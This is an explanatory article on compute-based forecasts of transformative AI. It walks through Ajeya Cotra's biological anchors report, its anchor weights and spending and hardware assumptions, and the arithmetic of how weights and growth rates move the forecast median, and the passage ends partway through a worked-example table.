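# Combining compute-based AI timeline models by weight, and what drives the combined forecast

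## What a compute-based timeline forecast is and why it needs weights

A compute-based timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach some level of capability, based on how much computation it would take to train a system at that level. The forecaster estimates that amount, projects how much computation a developer could buy in each future year, and finds the first year in which the developer could buy enough. Because nobody knows in advance how much computation is enough, the best-known forecasts use several rival estimates, weight each by its plausibility, and merge them into one distribution of dates.

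*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, became the template for compute-based forecasts. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra's combined forecast put its arrival around 2050. By March 2026 that date looked late, as the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) described a discussion of dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

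### Computation and training

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behavior rule by rule. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky describes training as a massive amount of trial and error, in which the system guesses, say, the words in a recording, receives the right answer, and adjusts its internal settings, millions of times over. Each guess and adjustment consists of arithmetic, which costs money. A bigger system does more arithmetic per guess, and a harder task takes more guesses or longer ones.

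Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. FLOP measure the total amount of computation, while hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second. Forecasters write these totals as powers of ten, so 1e23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros, and they call each factor of ten an order of magnitude. Cotra estimates that training AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 1e23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took roughly 3e23 FLOP. Two years later, Google's PaLM took 2.5e24, a little under one order of magnitude more.

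Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives several reasons for basing a forecast on computation in its guide to Cotra's report. Researchers had proposed many of today's successful designs decades earlier, but the designs became competitive only once enough computation was available. The computation used in training runs had grown about 10 billion-fold since 2010, while algorithms for recognizing images had become only 44 times more efficient since 2012. Computation also has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack. These reasons don't prove that computation is the bottleneck. Karnofsky points out that a developer also needs researchers, experiments and some way of giving the system a huge number of tries at the task that matters, and the last of these could be prohibitively difficult.

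### The two halves of the forecast

One half of the forecast is the compute requirement, which is the FLOP needed to train the target AI with the algorithms of a stated year. The year matters because better algorithms reach the same result with less computation. Cotra used 2020 as the stated year.

The other half is affordable compute, the FLOP that the largest spender could buy for one training run in a given year. It grows when developers spend more and when hardware gets cheaper. Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) adds the length of the run, since using the same chips for twice as long gives twice the computation.

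Compute-based forecasts account for better algorithms through effective compute, which is computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If the algorithms of some later year need only a tenth of the computation that 2020 algorithms needed for the same result, a run of 1e26 FLOP in that year counts as 1e27 FLOP of effective compute on a 2020 base. A forecaster can instead leave affordable compute unchanged and lower the requirement by a factor of ten, which gives the same date. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes in its mid-2026 update that judging whether two results are the same requires some measure of capability, and that treating capability as a function of a single total for training compute looks increasingly doubtful.

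By Karnofsky's figures, training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days, weeks or months of thought would have cost around a million trillion dollars at the prices of the time, far more than all the wealth in the world. In Cotra's projections, spending on a large model can rise to $1 trillion and beyond. For a developer with $1 trillion, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still have to cut the cost by a factor of a million. The forecast date is the year in which the cost is projected to have fallen that far.

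Since both halves are uncertain, the output is a spread of dates, which forecasters usually present as a cumulative distribution: for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. Epoch AI reads these values off Cotra's curve:

| Year | Probability of TAI before that year |
|---|---|
| 2030 | about 8% |
| 2050 | about 47% |
| 2100 | about 78% |

The median is the year the curve crosses 50%, here 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The tails are the small probabilities at either end. In the early tail, the curve reaches 10% in 2031. The late tail is much longer, with about 22% of the probability after 2100 or on "never". An average date would make no sense for such a curve because "never" has no year, which is one reason forecasters quote medians.

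Cotra's curve gives the probability that enough computation will be attainable, which differs slightly from the probability that someone will have built the system. Cotra thought the curve overestimates the probability of TAI in the early years, because regulation or other unforeseen obstacles could delay a project, and underestimates it in distant years, because researchers will probably have found other routes to TAI by then.

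### Why the requirement is the uncertain half

Forecasters can estimate how much compute will be affordable by extending past trends in chip prices, training budgets and efficiency gains, though they may disagree about when those trends will change. There was no such history for the compute needed to train a transformative system, because nobody had trained one when Cotra wrote. The human brain was the only working example of general intelligence, and it is not obvious which computation should count as its "training".

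One answer is the computation a human brain performs in its first 32 years. Cotra's central estimate of the brain's speed is about 1e15 FLOP per second, and 32 years is about a billion seconds, which makes 1e24 FLOP. After adjustments, chiefly because engineered systems tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, the median estimate is about 1e28 FLOP. Another answer is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved, for which the median is about 1e41 FLOP, thirteen orders of magnitude higher.

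The estimates between them start from the brain's speed and calculate how much training a neural network of matching power would need. They depend on the effective horizon length, which is how much subjective time a model must run before it gets one useful piece of training feedback. A model learning to write plausible English can get feedback on nearly every word, while one learning to plan a research project might have to work for months before anyone can tell whether the plan was good. The computation needed rises in proportion to the horizon length. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible and named the horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty. The resulting medians range from about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP.

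In Cotra's projections, as Epoch AI reports them, hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, and spending doubles every two years. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by ten roughly every two and a half years. At that rate, the spread of seven orders of magnitude in the compute requirement moves the forecast date by about 18 years, and by more once any of the three trends slows.

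The affordability half may also be wrong. Alexander cites a later analysis which found that Cotra had underestimated the annual growth of effective compute. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, places the serious error in the compute requirement instead, and calls estimating it "the hard part". A trend that is easy to extrapolate can still turn out wrong, so we can't judge how much an input distorted the forecast by how uncertain it looked in 2020.

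### From the brain's speed to the cost of training

Researchers have disagreed about the compute requirement since the method began. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1974 that matching the brain would take about 1e12 operations per second, a million times the speed of the machines that AI researchers then used. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls thinking that an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could reach that speed in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, doubted the argument when Moravec developed it in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). McCarthy commented on the paper (1976) that even a billion times the existing power might not be enough with the ideas of the day, but that existing computers might suffice if someone programmed them well enough, a range of at least nine orders of magnitude.

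Moravec's own estimate of the computing speed required also rose a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998. By the mid-1980s it was 1e13 operations per second, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by about 2020 or 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) compared the retina with robot vision programs, which needed about 1e9 instructions per second to match its function. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 1e14 instructions per second, and he expected cheap machines of that speed in the 2020s.

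The inventor Ray Kurzweil set the figure higher still. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to the book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil took 1e16 calculations per second as enough to reproduce what the brain's regions do, and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. The appendix estimates that simulating the important behavior of every neuron and connection would take about 1e19 calculations per second, but it bases its dates on the lower number. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil expected the $1,000 machine around 2020. The article calls processing power necessary but not sufficient, and predicts that the software for intelligence will be largely mastered by 2029.

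Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, drew a different lesson from the same hardware trends. In a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg projected supercomputers of 1e18 FLOP per second by 2020 and concluded that computer power was unlikely to remain the obstacle, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Legg also gave a probability distribution for the arrival of roughly human-level AI, with a most likely year of about 2025, an average of 2028, and a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman objected in the comments that anyone so confident of such a narrow window needs a good explanation of why other informed people disagree.

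Moravec and Kurzweil asked how fast a machine must run to do what a brain does from moment to moment. The computation needed to train such a machine is a separate quantity. Moravec mentioned it in passing in his 1998 paper, guessing that factories might train robots on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own computers, but his forecast dates do not depend on it. Cotra made the total computation needed for training central to her forecast. Later models have added a feedback loop. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI systems take over part of AI research, which speeds up the growth of effective compute.

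### Why forecasters weight several estimates

Shulman's objection applies to any forecast that rests on a single compute requirement. A forecaster can put a probability distribution around that figure, but the distribution will cover only the uncertainty within the reasoning behind it. The larger uncertainty is whether that reasoning is the right approach.

Cotra kept six hypotheses, which she calls biological anchors. An anchor is a hypothesis about how much computation the target AI requires or, in some later models, about what observed level of performance would mark its arrival. An anchor's weight is the share of probability the forecaster gives it. For Cotra, that is the probability that the minimum requirement is distributed roughly as the hypothesis predicts. The weights run from 5% to 30%, and another 10% covers the possibility that the true requirement is higher than all six anchors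 predict. A forecast based only on the anchor with the most weight would therefore have ignored possibilities to which Cotra gave a combined 70%.

A mixture averages the probabilities that the hypotheses assign to each outcome. The combined curve can therefore rise early because of the hypotheses with low compute requirements and still have a long late tail because of those with high requirements. Averaging the requirements themselves would help little, because the midpoint between 1e28 and 1e41 FLOP on a logarithmic scale is about 3e34 FLOP, which neither the argument from childhood nor the argument from evolution supports.

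The weights are judgments, though. Cotra based them on a qualitative discussion of each hypothesis and wrote that they depend on intuitions that may differ from person to person. Because the weights are explicit, other people can identify where they disagree. A critic who thinks that long horizons deserve 40% can enter that figure and see how the median changes. At the AI Futures Project, each author chooses separate weights for three ways of estimating the effective compute that the project's target requires. In its mid-2026 update, the three ways gave quite similar dates, so shifting weight among them should barely move the median. Cotra's anchors lie up to thirteen orders of magnitude apart, so changing their weights can move the median by decades.

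## How the 2020 biological anchors report combined six estimates

Four of the six anchors in Cotra's report use the computing speed of the human brain to estimate the size of a comparable neural network and then the compute needed to train it. The other two, the lifetime and evolution anchors, are based on the amount of computation that nervous systems have already performed.

### From the brain to a training run

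The human brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, and each fires between once every ten seconds and twice a second. Counting each firing as one to ten floating-point operations gives Cotra's central estimate of 1e15 FLOP per second. She took the estimate from a study by a colleague, Joe Carlsmith, and in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan she called it the most important number in the model. It ignores computation inside the neurons. Synapses outnumber neurons about a thousand to one, so the omission matters only if the inside of a neuron does more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse. Cotra acknowledged that many people would find this too simple for an organ as complicated as the brain.

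Hardware of that speed could run the brain's software, if anyone had it. Cotra needed to know how fast a model designed with 2020 methods would have to run instead, so she compared human-made devices with their natural counterparts. An eye resolves more detail than a camera and takes fewer resources to build. Solar panels convert sunlight better than leaves do but take far more resources to make. From such comparisons, she estimated that a model would need about 100 times as much computation as a brain. She then lowered this to about 10 times, because a transformative model would not have to do everything a person can.

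That leaves 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much material as a person does in one second. For a language model, Epoch AI explains, that is three or four words. The adjustment has to reflect the state of the art, since someone using the same method in 1960 could have started from the same brain speed. Cotra told Filan that she had made the distribution wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would change little.

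Cotra next estimated the number of parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. Cotra assumed that a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and the fastest human reactions take about a tenth of a second. A model running at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would then have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra chose a central value of 3e14, about 1,700 times as many as in GPT-3.

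The amount of training follows from a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs, where a data point is one useful piece of feedback. Cotra's central value for α, about 0.8, rests mainly on experiments with language models of up to a billion parameters. The GPT-3 project extended the pattern to 175 billion parameters, which is still far below 3e14.

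With α at 0.8, a model ten times as large needs about six times as many data points. Each data point also takes ten times as much computation, so the whole training run takes about 63 times as much. An error of one order of magnitude in the estimate of the brain's speed therefore changes the compute requirement by nearly two orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* fills in central values and reduces the formula to H × 1e30 FLOP, where the horizon length, H, is the only remaining variable.

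### Effective horizon length

The effective horizon length depends on the task. A model that plays StarCraft may get feedback on its play only after a ten-minute game, and one that tries a hard mathematics problem may work for an hour before it can check the answer. Filan's interview with Cotra gives the extreme example of an animal that lives for years before it either reproduces or doesn't, so a whole lifetime supplies a single data point.

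Noisy feedback is a different problem from late feedback. If a model that labels photographs learns only half the time whether its label was correct, developers can show it more photographs and process them all in parallel. They can't process the steps of a long task in parallel, because each step depends on the one before. Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, but developers were already training models to look further ahead. In 2015, models trained on Atari games took account of roughly the next seven seconds. By 2020, models trained on StarCraft and Dota took account of the next several minutes.

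Cotra's case for long horizons begins with how slowly models learn. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, while AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 400,000 years. GPT-3 did the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading, but in 2020 it was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar work about as fast as people do, and doubted that anyone would hand-write a learning algorithm that could do this. Developers might instead have to train a model to learn well, which researchers call meta-learning. Human learning ability evolved over generations that lasted months or years, so it might take about that long to tell which of two models learns better.

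Suppose, for example, that a model must learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, and that an hour of play yields one data point. Cotra assumed a model smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3 billion parameters, that uses 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. Each data point then takes 3.6e14 FLOP. The model needs about 60 billion data points, so the training run takes 2e25 FLOP, which would cost $200 million at 2020 prices. Nobody had much reason to pay that for a model that plays games, so the lack of such a model in 2020 did not show that the approach fails.

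There are also several ways in which a long task might need only a short horizon:

- People can judge steps along the way, much as adults praise a child for doing homework whose benefits lie years ahead.
- A model can learn short pieces of reasoning and chain them together.
- The long-range part of a skill may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's Dota system trained with a horizon of about two minutes for games lasting about 20, and its quick tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

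*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* adds that developers can do most of the training on short tasks and only a little on the long task. Multiplying by the long task's full length would then overestimate the training requirement.

Real tasks mix skills of different lengths, and the average length depends heavily on the mix. Cotra tried a model in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder goes to skills ten times as long, and so on up to about 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody had measured that share. Cotra was at first more sympathetic to the view that long skills would dominate the training compute, but ended up very uncertain.

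She therefore split the range into three bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale and made each a separate anchor.

| Anchor | Horizon length | Middle of the band | Middle × 1e30 FLOP | Cotra's median (FLOP) | Epoch AI's figure (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 3e31 | 1e31 | 1e32 |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3e34 | 3e34 | 3e34 |
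| Long horizon | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 3e37 | 1e38 | 1e37 |

Epoch AI's guide and the report give different medians for the short and long horizons. For each horizon, the simple product is halfway between the two medians on a logarithmic scale, and within half an order of magnitude of both. At the rates Cotra projected, half an order of magnitude is a little over a year of growth.

### The genome, lifetime and evolution anchors

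The genome anchor keeps the speed of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second but cuts the parameter count to 7.5e8, one for each byte in the human genome. The idea is that a compact genome can specify a large brain, so researchers might search among compact descriptions of a large model. Cotra assumed a horizon of one to 32 years, because evolution tests genomes a generation at a time. The median is about 3e33 FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds to 1e33. That is less than the medium-horizon median, despite the much longer wait for feedback, because a model with so few parameters needs relatively few data points.

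Cotra got the lifetime anchor by multiplying the 1e24 FLOP that a brain performs in 32 years by about a thousand, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary. One reason for the factor was that producing a trained mind is more like manufacturing a device than running one. Human-made artifacts tend to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture than their natural counterparts, while their energy use is only one to three orders worse. Another reason was that babies may be born with expectations about faces, objects and language that a model would have to learn. The result was 1e27 FLOP, and a later correction raised the median to 1e28.

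For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor since the first neurons did about as much computing as a nematode, a worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second. With 1e21 such animals alive at any time, together they performed 1e25 FLOP per second. Over about 1e16 seconds, that makes 1e41 FLOP. Cotra believed that researchers could improve on evolution but did not lower the median, partly to make up for what the calculation omits, such as the precursors of neurons. She had spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

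Some of the distributions gave significant probability to amounts of computation that companies had already bought or could easily have bought. Cotra thought that if $1 million had been enough for a transformative model, someone would probably have trained one. So she set the probability to zero below AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP, left it unchanged above 1e27, and reduced it by less and less in between. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, but less than 5% of any other. She told Filan that people who expected TAI within about five years objected that she was assuming efficient markets and nearly ruling out their view in advance, and she conceded that she "sort of" was.

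### What the weights mean and where they came from

If a short-horizon training run would produce a transformative model, a long-horizon run probably would too, but with far more compute. Because more than one approach could work, their probabilities of working may add up to more than 100%, so they can't serve as weights. Cotra instead weights each anchor by the probability that it requires the least compute of those that would work.

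Cotra started with the largest estimate, the evolution anchor, and assigned a 90% probability that this much computation or less would be enough. By her estimate, AlphaStar learned to play a complicated strategy game well using less computation than nervous systems performed in one second of evolution. Developers could also avoid some of evolution's waste, for instance by using smaller populations and clearer tests of fitness. Cotra thought it would be defensible to put the probability that more computation would be needed at 25% instead of 10%, but could not see how anyone would defend 50% or more.

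She then put 80% on the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less compute. She regarded the long horizon as a cautious default because it assumes a model somewhat larger than the brain, ordinary scaling of data, and no way to avoid long waits for feedback. She could see how someone might choose a figure closer to a third.

From the cheap end, Cotra assigned these weights:

- **Lifetime, 5%.** The anchor conflicts with the evidence that models need many more examples than people do. It also implies that a run costing between $30 million and $1 billion had a good chance of producing TAI in 2020, although several companies could have paid for one.
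- **Short horizon, 20%.** Several researchers had told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the cost of training.
- **Genome, 10%.** Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact model. If the anchor were right, a mouse-sized model that learns new games would have cost less than $3 million to train, and nobody had produced one. She still found the genome a plausible guide to how much of the training would need long horizons.
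- **Medium horizon, 30%.** Cotra thought this the likeliest anchor. Feedback after hours or days should allow more valuable work than feedback after seconds, and human guidance and other shortcuts might plausibly reduce a horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude.

These four add up to 65%. The long horizon gets 15%, which brings the total to the 80% she had already chosen, and the evolution anchor gets the 10% between 80% and 90%. Because both weights are remainders, anyone who changes one of the first four weights has to decide whether to keep the 80% and 90% fixed.

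Epoch AI's summary of the report reverses two of the weights above, giving 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long horizon. Those above are correct, because Cotra assigns 20% to the short horizon and about 35% in total to the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors. Swapping the two weights would change the probability of TAI by any given date by at most five percentage points.

Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". As a check, she tried equal weights on all the anchors, then on the three horizon anchors alone. Both medians were close to her own, but equal weights on all the anchors gave quite different probabilities for the next five or ten years.

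### What a developer could afford

AlphaStar's $1 million training run was the most expensive published, but Cotra guessed that companies had spent $2 million to $8 million on unpublished runs. Spending had been doubling every few months, and she assumed it would keep rising quickly until it reached $1 billion in 2025, which would take seven to nine doublings in five years.

For the years after 2025, Cotra estimated how much companies could raise and worked backwards to a growth rate. The large AI companies each held around $100 billion in cash and could perhaps borrow several hundred billion more, so a run costing a few hundred billion dollars seemed possible by 2040. To grow from $1 billion to that level in 15 years, spending must double about every two years. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares Cotra's inputs with those of experienced forecasters.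 Hadshar explains that the doubling time lengthens as spending nears a ceiling, and lists the spreadsheet's doubling time as 2.5 years. Without a ceiling, spending would reach about $180 billion in 2040 if it doubled every two years, or $64 billion if it doubled every 2.5 years.

Cotra based the ceiling on two American megaprojects, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which she took to show that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP on a single project for around four years. She expected TAI to be worth more, economically and strategically, so she raised this to 1% for five years, a total of 5% of one year's GDP. That sum has to pay for early experiments and researchers' time as well as the final training run. If the whole project costs five times as much as the run, the run can cost at most 1% of one year's GDP. Cotra applied this limit to the largest national economy, which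 she assumed would grow by 3% a year.

The factor of five is a guess. Cotra put the 2020 ratio at between 10 and 100 and expected it to fall to between two and ten. By the same reasoning, a ratio of two would put the ceiling at 2.5% of GDP, and a ratio of ten would put it at 0.5%. By the time she spoke to Filan, some people had told her that the 1% ceiling was implausibly high, and others that it was much less than a rational developer would pay for TAI. She projected that spending would reach the ceiling around 2050.

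In Cotra's forecast, a dollar buys 4e17 FLOP in 2025, so a $1 billion training run buys 4e26 FLOP. She expected hardware prices to halve every 2.5 years, then level off after about six orders of magnitude of improvement. The previous 75 years had brought twelve, and she guessed that the next 80 would bring half as many. Progress had slowed recently, but chips designed for machine learning and new technologies such as optical computing might help. According to Hadshar, Cotra considered the hardware numbers the least robust in her report, especially after 2040. In the interview with Filan, however, she said the least robust numbers were those for algorithmic progress.

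Cotra admitted that she had done very little research on algorithms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes this admission and identifies her estimate of algorithmic progress as the main cause of the late forecast. Her main evidence came from image recognition, where the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. Estimates for other problems ranged from 13 to 36 months. Cotra chose longer halving times because those problems have clear benchmarks that many researchers can work on directly. Researchers could not work directly on a transformative model in the same way, and it might also need separate progress on vision, language and movement.

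Each anchor has its own halving time and a limit on the total improvement:

| Anchor | Median with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight | Halving time | Limit on improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | 3.5 years | factor of 100 |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 20% | 3 years | factor of 100 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 3 years | factor of 1,000 |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | 2 years | factor of 1,000 |
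| Long horizon | 1e38 | 15% | 2 years | factor of 10,000 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 2 years | factor of 100,000 |
| None of these | above all the anchors | 10% | – | – |

The anchors that need less computation have less room to improve because Cotra assumed they are already closer to the best possible method. She told Filan that she had "basically nothing to go on" for the limits, but that they mattered mainly after 2060. They may matter earlier, because at its initial rate of improvement, the medium-horizon anchor would reach its 1,000-fold limit in about 20 years.

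### From an affordable model to a developed one

The combined curve for each future year is the weighted sum of the anchors' probabilities:

probability in year t = w₁ × p₁(t) + w₂ × p₂(t) + … + w₆ × p₆(t)

Here w is an anchor's weight and p(t) is the probability that its requirement, reduced by algorithmic progress, is affordable in year t. Hardware prices and spending each follow a single path, so almost all the spread in the forecast dates comes from uncertainty about the requirement. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who thought this made the model overconfident.

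Cotra gradually reduced the weight on "none of these", which adds nothing to the sum, from 10% to 3% by 2100 to allow for a breakthrough that makes an apparently impossible approach feasible. The anchors then have a combined weight of 97%, but the curve reaches only about 78%. The other 19 percentage points cover cases where one of the anchors is right but the computation is still too expensive.

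Open Philanthropy had particularly wanted to know whether TAI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, because a chance that high would justify spending more on AI risk and backing more specific plans. The model's estimate was about 20%.

Even a developer that can afford the final training run needs data and training environments, and has to make the model reliable, which could delay TAI. Filan added that a run of 1e30 FLOP would take about 1e5 days, or nearly three centuries, on a computer that performs 1e20 FLOP per second. Cotra replied that much of the work can happen in parallel. A model that needs 100 million data points can often process 100,000 at a time and finish in 1,000 steps. She was less sure this would work for the evolution anchor and the longest horizons, so some of the later dates could be even later.

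TAI could also arrive before anyone can afford the training run that the model assumes. Several specialized systems might together transform the economy before any single model could, or a model might be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and cost less to train than a balanced one. Progress in hardware and algorithms might also continue past the assumed limits, but more slowly. Cotra judged that the reasons to expect a later or earlier arrival roughly canceled out at the median, so she only rounded 2052 to 2050. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible, and in 2022 she moved her own to 2040.

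## The arithmetic of weights, growth rates and spending ceilings

The effect of an anchor's weight depends on how fast effective compute grows and when developers stop raising their spending. A hand calculation shows how these inputs interact, and its median falls within a decade of the full model's.

### The mixture and its median

In more compact notation, with wᵢ for the weight of anchor i and Fᵢ(t) for the probability that its compute requirement is affordable by year t, the mixture is

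F(t) = Σ wᵢ × Fᵢ(t)

If one anchor has a weight of 60% and a 70% chance of being affordable by 2040, and another has a weight of 40% and a 10% chance, the mixture gives 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%. This method averages the probabilities for each year separately. A forecaster could instead average the years in which the curves reach a given probability, which gives a narrower spread, as Yu, Taylor and Meng explain in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*.

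Now move a small weight e from anchor k to anchor j. The combined probability for year t changes by

e × (Fⱼ(t) − Fₖ(t))

Moving weight from one anchor to another therefore has no effect in years for which the two give the same probability. Nearly every anchor gives a probability close to zero in the very near future, and most give a probability close to one in the very distant future. Weights matter most in between, when one anchor's requirement has probably become affordable and another's has not.

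The median, m, is the year in which F reaches 50%. If moving the weight raises the probability for year m, the new curve must have crossed 50% earlier. How much earlier depends on the mixture's density f(m), which is the slope of the curve at the median, or the probability it gains per year. Dividing the rise by the slope gives

change in the median ≈ −e × (Fⱼ(m) − Fₖ(m)) / f(m)

Dividing by f is a standard result in statistics. *Interval estimators for ratios of independent quantiles and interquantile ranges* (2018) applies the same 1/f factor when a single outlying value replaces a small share of a distribution. *Conformalized Unconditional Quantile Regression* (2023) derives the effect by differentiating the slightly altered mixture at its quantile. In a timeline forecast, the difference between two anchors takes the place of the outlier.

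Cotra's curve rises from about 47% in 2050 to 50% in 2052, or roughly 1.5 percentage points a year near the median. Suppose one anchor has an 80% chance of being affordable by 2052 and another has a 20% chance. Moving 10 points of weight from the less likely anchor to the more likely one raises the combined probability by 0.1 × 60, or 6 points. The median then comes about 6 / 1.5 = 4 years sooner.

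The opposite move delays the median by more than four years, because the curve flattens. It rises only 28 points between 2052 and 2100, an average of about 0.6 a year, and at that rate a 6-point rise would take ten years. The true delay is between four and ten years. Where the curve is almost flat, even a small change in weight can shift the median by many years.

### What the residual weight does

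No Fᵢ can exceed 1, so F can't exceed the total weight on the anchors. If 10% of the weight is on "none of these", the limit is 90%. If an anchor has a long upper tail, its Fᵢ never quite reaches 1, so F approaches 90% without reaching it, and the forecast has no 90th percentile.

Cotra's charts show a placeholder distribution for this residual weight to the right of the evolution anchor, but its position does not affect the calculated dates. She assumed that if the requirement is larger than all six anchors predict, TAI will not arrive this century. Although she lowered the residual to 3% by 2100, the curve reaches only 78% by then, so the 90th percentile still lies beyond 2100.

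The residual also delays the median. With a 10% residual, the anchors can supply at most 90 percentage points of probability, so the combined forecast reaches its median when they have supplied 50 of those 90, or 56%. A residual of 25%, which Cotra thought someone could defend, would raise that share to 67%. With a residual above 50%, the forecast would have no median, however early the anchors' own dates were.

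### Turning orders of magnitude into years

If effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, a gap of D orders between two requirements becomes D/g years between their dates. Hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency multiply together, as *Transformative AI and Compute* sets out in its breakdown of the model, so on a logarithmic scale their growth rates add. A quantity that doubles every T years grows by 0.30/T orders a year:

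- Hardware prices that halve every 2.5 years contribute 0.12.
- Algorithms that need half as much computation every 2.5 years, which is within Cotra's range, also contribute 0.12.
- Spending that doubles every two years contributes 0.15.

The total is 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, or about a factor of 2.5. *Transformative AI and Compute* also itemizes how hardware could keep contributing its share of this growth. Over about 20 years, more efficient transistors might contribute a factor of 3 and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. Lower sale prices, economies of scale and spreading research costs over longer product lives might each contribute a factor of 2. Multiplied together, these factors give 144, or 2.2 orders of magnitude. That is 0.11 a year, close to the 0.12 above.

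A thousandfold difference in requirements, the width of one of Cotra's horizon bands, takes about 12 years to cross at 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, 8 years at 0.39 and 3 years at 1.03. With the same anchors and weights, faster growth brings the anchors' dates closer together, so it matters less which anchor has the most weight.

Errors in the growth rate matter more for distant anchors. Hobbhahn objects that using a single path for each trend makes the model overconfident, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* raises the same objection. Its author expected hardware prices to keep halving every three or four years, or more slowly, and put only about a 20% chance on a sustained return to faster progress. A commenter replied that adding uncertainty about the trends would make very early dates more probable, as well as very late ones.

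The arithmetic supports the reply, but the late tail thickens more than the early one. Suppose that the requirement is 7.3 orders of magnitude away. Growth of 0.39 orders of magnitude a year covers the distance in 19 years. If growth is 0.1 faster, the date comes about four years sooner, and if it is 0.1 slower, the date comes more than six years later. If the requirement is very low, the date hardly depends on growth. Hadshar compared Cotra's estimates with those of experienced forecasters, who expected slower growth in spending and hardware, but notes that even the forecasters' figures remain compatible with very short timelines if TAI needs little computation.

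### A worked example

The following example simplifies Cotra's model. It replaces each anchor's distribution with a single point, Epoch AI's rounded figure for the median requirement, and uses one rate of algorithmic progress for all anchors.

In Cotra's model, $1 billion spent on a training run in 2025 buys 4e26 FLOP, or 10^26.6. Algorithmic progress halves the compute required every 2.5 years, so five years of progress since 2020 multiplies effective compute by four, to 10^27.2 FLOP.

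It then grows by 0.39 orders of magnitude a year until spending reaches the ceiling of 1% of GDP. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. If it grows 3% a year, 1% of it will be about $400 billion in 2042. Spending that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years reaches about that level in the same year. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, which adds 0.01 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.15, so total growth falls to 0.25 a year.

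By 2042, effective compute has gained 17 × 0.39 = 6.6 orders and stands at 10^33.8. The medium-horizon anchor needs 3e34 FLOP, or 10^34.5, which takes another 2.6 years at the slower rate. That makes its date late 2044, which rounds to 2045. The same method gives the other dates:

| Anchor | Requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Running total | Date with 1% ceiling | Date with 3% ceiling | Date with no ceiling | Date at 1.03 orders a year, no ceiling |
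|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | 5% | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 | 2026 |
| Short horizon | 1e32 | 20% | 25% | 2037 | 2037 | 2037 | 2030 |
| Genome | 1e33 | 10% | 35% | 2040 | 2040 | 2040 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | 65% | 2045 | 2044 | 2044 | 2032 |
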